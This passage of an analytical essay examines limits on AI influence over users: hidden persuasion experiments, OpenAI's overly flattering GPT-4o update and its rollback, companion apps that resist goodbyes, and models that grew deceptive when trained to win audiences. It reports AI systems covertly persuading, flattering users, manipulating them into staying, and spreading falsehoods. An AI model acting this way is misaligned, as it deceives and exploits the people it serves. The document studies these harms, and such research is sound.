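Hidden persuasion was weak in the experiment partly because there was so little of it. The secret instructions came into play in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users never encountered them. When the chatbot did raise basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The result is therefore weak evidence that hidden influence hardly works in general. Even if that were true, a ban on hidden influence would prevent little harm as well as forgo little good.

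The rarity of the hidden arguments explains only part of their weaker effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who encountered them was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Brief asides may persuade less than a sustained discussion.

A smaller test within the same study measured hidden influence when the subject was certain to come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly told it to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. With a tutor or therapy chatbot the subject always comes up, because every conversation concerns what the chatbot is there to change. Velez and colleagues' main result is therefore reassuring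 about a general assistant with a political agenda, but much less so about a specialised one.

For a feed, a ban on hidden influence could forbid almost all beneficial influence, because recommenders don't tell users when they are about to change their tastes, for example by teaching them to like jazz. How much benefit would be lost then depends on how well the influence works once it is disclosed. In conversations, much of the benefit seems to survive. People rated the open chat about basic income far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a neutral chat, and it changed their minds anyway. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that debunking works whether people think they are talking to an AI or to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* extends the result to health, where,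 according to the rest of its title, chatbots work "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". An assistant that discloses it is a machine may therefore lose a little persuasive power, but not most of it.

The larger loss may come from conversations that never take place. Participants in these studies were paid to talk, but in ordinary use people can close the window when a chatbot says it wants to change their mind. Velez and colleagues also used a model that predicts users' ratings to compare replies to the same messages. The subtle replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones, so a company that trains on ratings may push its assistant towards subtle persuasion. But users who had received the hidden persuasion were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it, although they had sent about as many messages as everyone else, so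 a company may lose nothing by giving up hidden persuasion.

The inference holds for a general assistant that would otherwise slip its maker's opinions into unrelated conversations. Users lose almost nothing if that is banned. The inference does not hold for tutors, therapy chatbots or feeds, where hidden influence could be strong and some of it could be welcome.

### Who decides which influence is beneficial

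It seems safe to call ending someone's belief in a conspiracy theory a benefit and creating such a belief a harm. But the maker of a widely used assistant would have to make thousands of such judgements about diet, religion, careers and politics, on behalf of people who disagree with the company and with one another. Critics can object that nobody is entitled to make these judgements, least of all a company that profits from some of the answers. If they are right, the good that a constraint forbids should not count against the constraint, because the company was not entitled to provide it.

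A company cannot avoid the question by choosing not to intervene, however, since any design influences its users in some direction. Leaving Diana on the sofa puts what she wants now ahead of what she will want in an hour. But a company can let users decide, by asking for consent, disclosing what it is trying to do, or checking afterwards whether they endorse the change.

Consent works well when people know what they are agreeing to. On a good day, Diana could tell the trainer to ignore her complaints on a bad one. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. She has consented to both policies, so the assistant still has to choose between them.

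Consent is weakest for changes that people can judge only after going through them. Derek would eagerly sign up for help in becoming a poet, and would regret it. The funk listener might decline two months of shapeless-sounding records and miss something they would have loved. People with a false belief have a different reason to refuse, since they do not think they are wrong.

Disclosure lets users discount what they hear and lets outsiders check it, but it does not help users much in judging whether the arguments are good. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly to persuasion. A system whose aim is fully disclosed can therefore still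 persuade people with falsehoods. The company behind a feed may also have no intention of changing users that it could disclose. If a taste for outrage is a side effect of maximising clicks, the company can honestly disclose only that its product may change people in ways nobody planned.

Requiring AI models to be accurate deals with part of this problem. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which AI models were told to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Such a rule would hinder the debunking conversations little, because the fact-checker faulted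 so few of their claims. Somebody still has to decide what is accurate, but that is easier to defend than deciding what people should want. The rule doesn't help with jazz, poetry or exercise, and it helps little with basic income, where both sides can make their case with true statements.

Influence can produce its own endorsement. This is a problem for the most attractive reply, endorsement on reflection, which is also how this section defined beneficial influence. As a believer, Bob gives the conspiracy feed 100 points at every step. Alice's assistant could learn to soothe her worries about her health, and she would then eat badly and be truly satisfied with its help.

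People in real experiments respond similarly. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory, participants who heard the arguments for it rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the arguments against it, and they reported greater trust in AI. A company that used satisfaction surveys to separate good influence from bad would have kept the version that misled people. Sycophantic assistants benefit from the same weakness in ratings.

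Each of the obvious fixes matches or nearly matches one of the eight objectives. Asking people afterwards is the final reward objective, under which converting Bob is acceptable. Asking them beforehand is the initial reward objective, which would mean showing conspiracy theories indefinitely to a man who already believed in them. Requiring both answers to agree is close to unambiguous desirability, which would prevent Diana from getting her workout when she is tired.

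Philosophers have proposed asking an idealised person instead, someone fully informed, calm and unbiased. Carroll and colleagues reply that nobody can be put in that condition. Roderick Firth, one of the idea's originators, thought such an observer would have to know everything. A company would therefore have to guess what its users' ideal selves would say, and that guess would just be the company's own judgement. Adding ideal selves to the unambiguous desirability test would make it forbid even more influence, because each added self could veto it.

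A more practical test is whether the endorsement survives an attempt to undo the influence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory. In the 2024 study, the effect of arguing against one lasted at least two months, although nobody tried to argue participants back into their beliefs. A company could show a sample of users the best case against whatever its assistant had persuaded them of, wait a few weeks, and ask again. This would detect influence that depends on people not having heard the other side.

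It would catch little of what a feed does, because a taste is not an error that evidence can correct. If the company switched off the recommendations for a month, the jazz lover and the outrage reader might both ask for them back. Years of recommendations may also have changed whether users are glad to have the taste.

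## Usage lost when assistants stop flattering and holding on to users

An assistant trained to please its users can become sycophantic, flattering them or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Forbidding sycophancy is an influence constraint because flattery changes what people believe about themselves and how readily they turn to the assistant. A company that forbids sycophancy may lose some users who enjoyed it.

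OpenAI has released more and less flattering versions of ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people, and its employees have told journalists a lot about what happened.

### An update that won its tests

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In early 2023, when the company started tracking how often people used ChatGPT, some staff didn't see why that mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

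That month, engineers were preparing the update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training. They built many versions of GPT-4o, the default model at the time, and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The company had no sycophancy test that could have stopped the launch, and it relied on users' positive response.

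HH reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began to withdraw HH on Monday.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have removed more of the flattery, but GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

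### A safer model and a "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o and removed the older model. GPT-5 validated users less and was better at challenging delusional thinking, and some users found it cold. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it.

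In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set several goals, including increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid".

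In December Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on them and could now benefit from the extra engagement. OpenAI also postponed its advertising plans to concentrate on ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025).

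OpenAI restored some of the warmth in its next versions but kept some of the restraint. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In January 2026 the company made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational, and the following month it retired GPT-4o for good. People who were attached to the old model complained to Fortune (2026) and on social media that GPT-5.2's guardrails discouraged the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

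ChatGPT kept growing, though more slowly than OpenAI wanted. It had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and 800 million by November, but missed the company's target of one billion by the end of the year (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*, 2026). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion by December 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI's method can count one person several times.

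### How much usage was at stake

HH won in A/B tests, which is good evidence that a more flattering version brings people back more often. OpenAI has not published the size of the difference. Someone who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that training on user signals had produced "a 'wow' bump" in the number of daily users.

According to the same newspaper story, as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, many of the signals came from users choosing which of two answers they preferred, a choice ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. The story also reports that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices did not do appreciably better on internal tests of science or reasoning. The extra use therefore probably came from how the model talked to people. Flattery was part of that, but users may also have preferred a friendlier tone or a clearer layout, which a rule against sycophancy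 would not forbid.

No published figure isolates the usage that OpenAI lost by making ChatGPT less flattering. The 5% in the Code Orange memo is a target for growth, not an estimate of the loss. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides its tone, and it arrived while competitors were improving. To measure the loss, OpenAI would have to randomly assign users to the same model with or without the flattery and follow them for months.

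In about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, users seek life advice, according to an internal OpenAI document reported in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). As a rough calculation, if flattery attracts people only in these conversations, and removing it cut the number of such conversations by a tenth, ChatGPT would lose 1.5% of all its conversations. DT Next's *High-wire act* puts OpenAI's revenue in 2026 at a rate of $24 billion a year. If revenue fell in the same proportion, the company would lose $360 million a year, though part of its revenue comes from businesses that would hardly notice the change.

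The most attached users are too few to account for much of ChatGPT's use. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if each of them used it twenty times as much as the average user, their share of total use would be only 3%.

Both calculations could be too low. HH also flattered people about their business plans, and someone who leaves for a warmer assistant will use it for homework questions and spreadsheets too. The "wow" bump also suggests an effect on ordinary users.

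GPT-4o's low use in its last months is weak evidence that few people wanted the old style. When OpenAI retired the model, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune estimates at about 100,000 people. But OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, who had to select it themselves, and had already made the newer models warmer. By January, most people who had missed GPT-4o in August had either lost access to it or been offered a newer model that was more like it.

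### What people choose in experiments

Controlled studies can separate the effect of flattery from everything else that changes when a company releases a new model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

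Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. This is a stated intention, so it does not mean that 13% more people would have come back.

The comparison by Cheng and colleagues probably exaggerates what a company would lose by ending flattery. They compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that disapproved of the user's actions, because readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. A company that stopped flattering users would be unlikely to express disapproval in every conversation.

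In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people held short conversations with three unlabelled assistants: a sycophantic one that affirmed their views, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, and they did not credit it with better advice.

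A company can infer little about how much use it would lose from a majority in a forced choice, since someone who prefers the flattering assistant might use the impartial one almost as often. A longer trial by the same researchers gives a better idea of how strong the preference is. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with one of the three assistants or used none. The gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the AI and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, a small effect on a seven-point scale. But the researchers set the schedule of conversations, so participants could not show a preference by using the assistant more.

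In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed HH on its focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This would help if people tired of flattery, as the user in the earlier clickbait example tired of clickbait. But in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic assistant made people feel more understood from the start, and its lead grew, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. A company that optimised for satisfaction after three weeks might therefore still end up with a flattering assistant, though perhaps a subtler one than HH.

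Some of the usage a company would give up is of doubtful value to users. After the live conversations in Cheng and colleagues' study, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

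### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Some companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, try to stop users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues held 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps and ended each one by saying goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. These replies included accusations that the user was leaving too soon, pleas, and hints that the companion had something more to say. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

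In an experiment testing whether this works, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it instead said that it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics also worked, but less well. Some people stayed out of curiosity and others to reply in anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving.

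The team found that nearly a quarter of users on three real apps say goodbye before they leave. If a quarter of conversations end that way, 37% of the replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, and each manipulative reply adds 82 seconds, as the most effective tactic did, then the average conversation gets about eight seconds longer, which is less than 1% of a 15-minute conversation. An app that gave up these tactics would therefore lose very little time per conversation. It could lose more usage overall if the tactics also make people come back sooner, which the experiment did not measure.

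Giving up these farewells could even help apps keep users. Another 1,137 people each read one farewell and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the companion pleaded with the user to stay, and 74 after it pretended to grab the user's arm. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that De Freitas warned developers about the risk of losing users, bad publicity and lawsuits.

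But the companion's offer to say one more thing scored 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell's score. The offer was also the most effective way to keep people in the conversation. Using it seems to do the company no harm, so a profit-seeking company that read these results would keep it and drop the pleading.

### Customers who want accuracy

The backlash against HH is the best evidence that sycophancy can also drive people away. OpenAI's most vocal users hated the version, although it had done well in A/B tests, and the company withdrew it within days. Yet GG, which Altman also considered too sycophantic, remained in use without a comparable backlash. Like users of companion apps, people seem to tolerate or enjoy flattery unless it is blatant.

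Flattery should matter less to businesses. A firm that uses an assistant to write software or check contracts loses money when the assistant approves a mistake, even if the employee enjoyed the conversation. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after its rival Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, but it did not connect the missed targets to ChatGPT's personality. Still, if training on user preferences does little to improve an assistant's science or reasoning, it is a poor way to win those customers back.

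Paying individual subscribers persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. OpenAI says that some of them wanted it for creative work and preferred its warmth, so willingness to pay doesn't show that someone wants a blunter assistant.

Even people who want accuracy may choose a flattering assistant by mistake. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest when it had only repeated their own view, and they trusted its competence 6 to 8% more. If customers find a sycophantic assistant more convincing, a company can't count on attracting them with an honest one, even when they want honest advice.

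Still, some people want an assistant that doesn't flatter them. When people chose between three assistants, 45% did not pick the sycophantic one, and those who picked the assistant that challenged them were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company could keep both groups by letting users choose, as OpenAI does with its "candid" and "friendly" settings. It would lose less usage because the people who most enjoy flattery could still select it.

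### How the assistant earns its money

A company that charges a flat subscription fee has little reason to prolong conversations, but it still gains if subscribers become attached and stay longer. Bloomberg reports that cancellations are a continuing problem for OpenAI, so a company in its position has good reason to make its assistant likeable even if it would prefer shorter conversations.

Advertising rewards long conversations as well as attachment. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it said it does not optimise for time spent there. That promise would rule out the companion apps' tricks, but not a version like HH, which won because people came back on more days. The Code Orange goal was also about daily users.

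Agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software, shift companies' incentives towards accuracy, because flattery doesn't make up for a mistake such as a ticket for the wrong day. Flattery is still useful to the company when users can't easily check the work. Agents that shop for users also give the company a new reason to influence what users want, since sellers might pay it to do so, and it could profit without lengthening the conversation.

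### What developers say about engagement

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic" when the company released HH (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025). The rule failed because no launch test enforced it and the A/B tests favoured breaking it. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over personality or honesty problems even when A/B tests look good. By July 2025, according to the brief, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

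An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH was a counterexample, because people returned to it more often even though OpenAI itself decided that it was worse for them.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Its models should now serve what people value, and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. This is hard to apply when someone asks for encouragement about a plan that is likely to fail. The user will stay content if the assistant follows the instruction, but may not return if it points out the flaw.

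Anthropic addresses reliance more directly in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to depend on it when this is not in their interest, but it may accept reliance that they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because they benefit and not because they feel compelled. A count of daily users includes people who return for either reason, so a company that judges its updates by that count could break such a policy without noticing.

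## Whether competition undoes voluntary restraint

A company that counts its daily users will notice if restraint sends them to a competitor. OpenAI declared its Code Orange under strong competitive pressure, after a safer model had struck some users as cold. Many people expect every company that restrains its product to come under similar pressure and give way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Restraining a system's influence lowers engagement.
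2. Lower engagement lowers profit.
3. Users do not reward restraint enough to make up the loss.
4. Unrestrained rivals can take the restrained company's users.
5. Restraint will therefore not last unless the law imposes it on everyone.

A constraint is commercially stable if a profit-seeking company would keep it even though the law doesn't require it and rivals are free to drop it. The argument implies that no constraint on influence is commercially stable, but its premises fit some constraints much better than others.

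### How much use and profit are at stake

Strong constraints reduce use, by as much as 35% when Kalra's video app showed random posts. But several milder changes, including the weaker of Facebook's two demotions of objectionable posts, did not measurably reduce use. A company that adopts a constraint like that gives its competitors no advantage.

Lower engagement usually costs a subscription service less than it costs a company that sells advertising. An employee who works on Netflix's recommender went further in a comment on *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay by Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. The employee argued that Netflix has a financial reason to maximise subscriptions rather than viewing, so if people pay for what they want, its interests should match theirs.

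The same employee raised the difficulty that subscribers may say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. If Netflix recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled, it would be unclear which they truly preferred. Either way, Netflix would lose money by doing what its subscribers had asked. Even a subscription service can profit from a product that people pay for and regret.

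### Whether users reward restraint

Many people want help using these products less. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The app also let a randomly chosen subset set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Most of this subset could not immediately override their limits.

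According to the researchers' later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), 89% of these people set limits without being paid to, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits that restricted their use. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

A separate treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had weakened the habit. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day that people would not have chosen to spend if they had decided in advance.

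The limits that users valued at $4.20 covered several companies' products, which was part of their value, so the figure may overstate what one company could charge for limiting only its own. Over three weeks, 22 minutes a day adds up to 7.7 hours. A company that lost all of that time but could charge every user $4.20 would come out ahead if it earned less than about 55 cents from an hour of use. But if YouTube limited its own users, they could switch to Instagram. Independent apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen already offer help with self-control on other companies' products, but any payments go to the apps' makers and not to the platforms that lose the time.

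Because of the habit effect, a company's loss from restraining itself can also grow over time. Its users gradually lose the habit of opening the product, and they may not return at once if the company ends the restraint.

The experiment probably overstates how many people would use limits in ordinary life. Its surveys walked participants through setting them, and Allcott and colleagues expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. Most major platforms and devices already have such tools, often buried in settings menus, and people rarely use them. The Netflix employee likewise said that user controls often fail because nobody uses them. Because few people use optional limits, keeping them costs companies little and protects few users.

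Demand also varies widely. About 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42% wanted no change. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A restrained product would have to attract enough people with severe self-control problems to make up for annoying those who were content with their use. Even people who would benefit may undervalue such a product, because participants without limits repeatedly underestimated their own future use, by about 4% on average.

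People may also keep using a product that they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments that gave college students incentives to answer honestly. The students benefited from both platforms by the usual measure, which holds everyone else's use fixed. The overall effect was negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users, such as social exclusion. Large shares of active users would have preferred each platform not to exist.

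Suppose a student would be $10 better off if TikTok had never existed. But if she quit alone, she would miss what her friends were talking about and be $30 worse off than she is now. She would pay up to $30 to keep her account and up to $10 to abolish the platform, but TikTok would see only a loyal user in its data. She also can't reward a calmer rival by moving there alone, because her friends would still be on TikTok. The experiments covered a platform's existence but not its design, so they don't show how many of these students would be satisfied with a more restrained TikTok.

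Users can also train the feed they already have. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much foresight this takes. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener decides deliberately whether to start a recommended song, but how long the session lasts depends on impulse. The singer's songs produce longer sessions, so an algorithm that maximises engagement favours them.

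To change the recommendations, the listener has to refuse the singer's songs and do without some enjoyment now. Suppose a session of calm music is worth 10 to the listener and a session of the singer is worth 8. If enough other users like the singer for the algorithm to recommend those songs by default, refusing them pays only if the listener looks far enough ahead:

recommendations to look ahead > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of singer)

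Here the answer is 10 / (10 − 8), or five. If the singer were worth 9.5, it would be twenty. A listener who does not look that far ahead judges it better to accept every song, which leads the algorithm to keep recommending the singer.

A button that signals "not this" would help, even if pressing it took some effort. If that effort counts as 1 in the model and the singer's sessions last twice as long as the calm ones, the listener needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of five. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm can predict how they behave, so real users may find the feed harder to steer. The model may also explain why companies see so little demand for restraint in their data, since a user who has given up steering the feed behaves just like one who is happy with it.

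When users work together to correct a platform's feed, the platform may gain from not having corrected it itself. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study campaigns in which people deliberately engage with posts that they think an algorithm suppresses. In their model, a well-chosen campaign improves recommendations for a neglected minority. Under common assumptions about platforms' goals, it also benefits the platform, because the participants have to engage more.

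So users do value restraint, and some would pay for it. The difficulty is making sure that the company that restrains itself benefits. This should be easiest when people pay for the product directly and can judge it well, and hardest when the product is a free feed that all their friends use.

### Whether competition makes products more addictive

Some users go elsewhere when a feed becomes less engaging, as people with chronological feeds did in Meta's 2020 experiments. Those experiments changed the feeds of some users while rivals carried on as before, so they did not measure how rivals would redesign their products in response.

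Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model that response in *Addictive Platforms*. In their model, each platform is free to use and earns money in proportion to the time people spend on it. Platforms first choose how addictive to be. Users then see these choices, decide which platforms to join, and divide a limited amount of time between them. Making a platform more addictive lowers the benefit of joining it but makes each extra minute there more attractive. Users would therefore rather join the less addictive of two platforms, but if they join both, they spend more time on the more addictive one.

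The effect is easiest to see with numbers. In one example that Ichihashi and Kim plot, the enjoyment a user gets from a platform is

enjoyment = 1 − e^(−(a − d))

where a is the time spent there and d is its addictiveness. Each unit of time also costs the user 0.5, because they could have done something else with it.

Suppose a user has 0.6 units of time and two platforms, neither of them addictive. The user spends 0.3 on each and gets a net benefit of 0.22. If one platform raises its addictiveness to 0.05, the user shifts time towards it until the last minute is equally attractive on both, which happens at 0.325 and 0.275. The addictive platform gains 8% more of the user's time, and its rival loses the same amount. The user is slightly worse off but still prefers having both platforms to having only the non-addictive one.

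The rival has the same incentive, so addictiveness rises on both platforms until it reaches about 0.07, beyond which the user would drop a platform. Each platform is then back to 0.3 units of the user's time, and the user's benefit has halved to 0.11. A single platform with no competitors would not have become addictive, because it would already have had all of the user's time.

Competition has the opposite effect when the user has more time to spare:

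| Time the user has | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Two, competing | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two, competing | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When the user has 1.0 units of time available, a single platform makes itself more addictive to win time that the user would otherwise spend offline, and it stops only when the user is about to leave. Two competing platforms have to stop sooner, because the user could leave either one and still have the other. Competition therefore undermines restraint mainly when companies are competing for time that people would spend on one feed or another anyway. Ichihashi and Kim show that, under certain conditions, adding enough platforms always causes competition to undermine restraint, because the same amount of time is divided among more of them. This outcome is therefore more likely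 for someone who already divides several hours a day between five apps.

The model also has two cases in which competition removes addictiveness altogether. In one, each person joins only one platform, so companies have to win users before they can hold their attention. In the other, platforms earn their money from a fixed price instead of from attention. Both cases could apply to assistants, since many people may pay for only one, but they depend on users recognising an addictive product before they choose it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described a sycophantic assistant as objective, so they might well choose it because they think it is honest.

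In the model, users won't limit their own time to influence platforms, because one person's limit has no effect on how a platform designs its product. All users could benefit if everyone accepted a limit. The people who set limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues did so for a different reason, to control themselves. The model mostly leaves out self-control problems, network effects, and differences between users.

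### What models learn when they compete for an audience

Training language models to win may also make them dishonest, even if no company intends it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

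The models were instructed to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked their messages for problems such as claims unsupported by the product description. These are the results with text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training had not made the model more popular than its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
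| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the last row. The rate nearly tripled, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deception, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. Those pairs combine results from different models or training methods, so the table is a better guide to which changes occurred together.

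People seem to share some of the simulated audience's tastes. In 925 comparisons of Llama's product descriptions, human participants preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. El and Zou did not run the same check for elections or social media. When they repeated the training with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies, the models became at least as popular on average, but the harm was less consistent. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

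These results support the idea that pressure to please an audience can erode honesty, but they are weak evidence that honest competitors must lose. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation rate fell by more than a quarter, so the extra appeal did not have to come from falsehoods. To find out how much honesty hurts a model's chances of winning, someone would have to train a model for popularity while penalising false claims, then see how often it lost to a model trained without the penalty. The experiment also had no rival companies or users who could leave, since each model competed only against other drafts and versions of itself.

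### Two games with the same temptation

Even if companies that restrain their products always lose users to rivals, they may or may not welcome a rule that restrains all of them. Two invented markets illustrate both cases. Each has two companies, which choose once a year whether to restrain their products. In each cell, the first number is the company's own profit and the second is its rival's.

Game A:

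| | Rival restrained | Rival unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrained | 93, 93 | 85, 104 |
| Company unrestrained | 104, 85 | 100, 100 |

Game B:

| | Rival restrained | Rival unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrained | 100, 100 | 85, 108 |
| Company unrestrained | 108, 85 | 95, 95 |

In both games, a company earns more by dropping restraint, whatever its rival does. In Game A, it earns 104 instead of 93 if the rival is restrained, and 100 instead of 85 if it is not. In Game B, the figures are 108 instead of 100, and 95 instead of 85. Economists call restraint a dominated strategy in such games. If the companies choose only once and care only about profit, neither will restrain its product.

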